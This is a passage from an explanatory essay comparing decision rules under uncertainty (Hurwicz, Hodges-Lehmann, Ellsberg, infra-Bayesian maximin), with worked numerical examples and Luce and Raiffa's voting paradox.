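If A yields profit every time, the agent can't tell the first hypothesis from the third, and it has to keep choosing A to do well under the first. Likewise, if A yields goodwill every time, it has to keep choosing A to do well under the second. So if the third hypothesis is true, the agent may end up with almost no goodwill in the first case or almost no profit in the second, and score close to 0 when B would have scored 0.8. The designer can avoid this by adding profit and goodwill before taking a single worst case, since A then always yields 1.

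As far as Kosoy can tell, rules whose score never falls when a hypothesis allows more possibilities are also learnable. These rules amount to assuming that nature cooperates with the agent, and she doesn't find them very interesting. The sum of such a rule and maximin is not learnable in general. The Hurwicz rule is such a sum, so its success must depend on using the same reward for the best and the worst case.

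Kosoy poses an open question: do any other learnable rules exist among those whose scores change continuously? If some do, they would generalise infra-Bayesianism in interesting ways. If none do, she thinks that would be a new kind of argument for maximin, because as far as she knows nobody has used learnability as an axiom of decision theory.

Learnability doesn't guarantee the agent a minimum payoff, though. In the earlier example, where Trial always yields 40 and Build yields anything from 0 to 100, a Hurwicz agent with α below 0.6 makes the same mistake as the best-case reasoner and keeps building even if it gets nothing.

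### The best average above a required floor

A designer who has a rough idea of the probabilities can use them without trusting them completely. Hodges and Lehmann (1952), in *The use of Previous Experience in Reaching Statistical Decisions*, proposed considering only those procedures whose largest risk exceeds Wald's minimax risk by no more than a chosen amount. Among these, the statistician picks the one with the lowest average risk under a prior guessed from previous experience. In terms of payoffs, with p as the guessed prior and L as the required floor, the rule is

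$$\max_{a\in A}\ \sum_{w}p(w)\,u(a,w)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\min_{w\in W}u(a,w)\ge L$$

With probabilities of 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05 in the running example, the choices are:

| Required floor L | Actions allowed | Choice | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Wait, Trial, Build | Build | 81 |
| 8 | Wait, Trial | Trial | 25.4 |
| 10 | Wait | Wait | 10 |

No action has a floor above 10, so if a designer requires a higher one, no action qualifies. Hodges and Lehmann avoid this by setting the required floor, L, to the best available floor minus an allowance. Here, an allowance of 2 gives L = 8.

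The agent will use the 100 free trials if the designer accepts a slightly lower worst case. Suppose the designer sets a floor of 0.49, instead of the 0.5 from never switching, and guesses that every success rate is equally likely. The best policy is then to switch after more than 50 successes, so the agent no longer needs a perfect record. The worst expected payoff of this policy is about 0.493.

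If the guessed prior is wrong, the agent may choose badly, but it still gets at least L as long as the actual world is on the list. For example, if L is 8 and the true probability of Bad is 0.95, an agent that chooses Trial gets at least 8.

Randomising lets the agent mix its options. If L is 5, an agent that can't randomise chooses Trial. An agent that can randomise could build 37.5 per cent of the time and choose Trial otherwise, which gives an average of about 46 and an expected payoff of 5 in Bad. This meets the floor only on average, since the agent still gets 0 in Bad whenever it builds.

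Doom also causes trouble for this rule. It lowers every action's floor to 0, so no action meets a requirement of 8. If the designer has set an allowance instead, all three actions qualify and the agent builds, even with an allowance of 0. Before setting the floor, a designer worried about this can leave out worlds where the agent's choice makes no difference.

### Weighting the average by confidence

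In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), Daniel Ellsberg turned Hodges and Lehmann's idea into a weighted average. His agent has a best estimate of the probabilities and a number ρ between 0 and 1 that measures its confidence in that estimate. It scores each action by ρ times the estimated average payoff plus (1 − ρ) times the lowest expected payoff over all the distributions that still seem reasonable.

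He had a case that the Hurwicz rule couldn't explain. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people prefer a bet on red to a bet on black. Both bets pay either 100 dollars or nothing, so a Hurwicz agent that looks only at those payoffs is indifferent. If a win counts as 6 and each colour's estimated chance is one third, red scores 2 at any confidence ρ because its odds are known. Black's estimated average is also 2, but its lowest expected payoff is 0, so it scores 0.5 when ρ is 1/4, and 1.5 if a sample from the urn raises ρ to 3/4.

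In the running example, if every distribution over Good, Mixed and Bad seems reasonable, the agent waits when ρ is below about 0.115, chooses Trial up to about 0.126 and builds above that. So the agent acts even with only slight confidence in the estimate.

This mixture is also maximin over a changed credal set, but a designer can write the set down in advance, and it doesn't change when someone offers the agent a new bet. Each distribution in the set combines the estimate, with weight ρ, and a reasonable distribution, with weight 1 − ρ. This is the credal set of an infra-Bayesian agent with two hypotheses, one in which the estimate is exact and one that allows every reasonable distribution.

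Ellsberg imagines a critic who complains that the rule counts the bad possibilities twice, since the estimate already includes them. His cautious agent replies that the estimate may be poor, and that the rule leads to actions whose expected payoffs depend less on the estimate. This reply is convincing if the agent has a reason to doubt its estimate, but then ρ should reflect how accurate such estimates have been in the past, whereas Ellsberg leaves it to the agent's judgement.

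He also warns that the rule favours the status quo. People know, or think they know, the odds of a familiar practice, while the odds of an innovation are vague. The rule may therefore lead an agent to stick with a familiar, high-risk practice, even when an innovation looks just as good on the best estimates.

### Are the numbers arbitrary?

A common objection to these rules is that the designer has to make up a number. In the running example, a Hurwicz agent builds at α = 0.8, chooses Trial at 0.9 and waits at 0.95, and the evidence doesn't favour any of these values over the others.

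Luce and Raiffa suggest finding α by asking someone what sure payoff x they would exchange for an action that pays either 0 or 1, when they know nothing about which. Then α = 1 − x, so a person who settles on 3/8 has an α of 5/8. This gives α a definite meaning, but it may not help with a single decision, because asking whether someone prefers a sure 10 to an unknown payoff between 0 and 100 is much the same as asking whether they would rather wait or build.

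The Hurwicz rule is more useful if one α can serve for many decisions, but the effect of a given α depends on the list of worlds. Adding an unlikely disaster or triumph to the list can change what the agent does. A designer therefore needs a list whose best and worst cases are both credible, as well as a value for α. The rule's main advantage over the alternatives is that it doesn't need probabilities.

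A required floor is easier to defend because it can come from outside the decision theory. A company may need a certain income to pay its debts. Where no such limit exists, the designer can still check how much each floor reduces the average payoff. In the running example, raising the floor from 0 to 8 lowers the average payoff by 55.6, and raising it from 8 to 10 lowers the average by another 15.4. These figures depend on the guessed prior, which Hodges and Lehmann's rule requires and Hurwicz's doesn't. Ellsberg's rule requires an estimate, a set of reasonable distributions and a level of confidence.

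A designer who can't choose between the rules might let them vote, but Luce and Raiffa show that this can fail. They compare three actions by maximin, by the Hurwicz rule with α = 3/4, and by the plain average:

| Action | Payoffs in three worlds | Worst payoff | Hurwicz score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 12, −3 | −3 | 0.75 | 3.67 |
| B | 5, 5, −1 | −1 | 0.50 | 3.00 |
| C | 0, 10, −2 | −2 | 1.00 | 2.67 |

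Two of the three rules prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. So whichever action the agent picks, a majority of the rules prefer another action.
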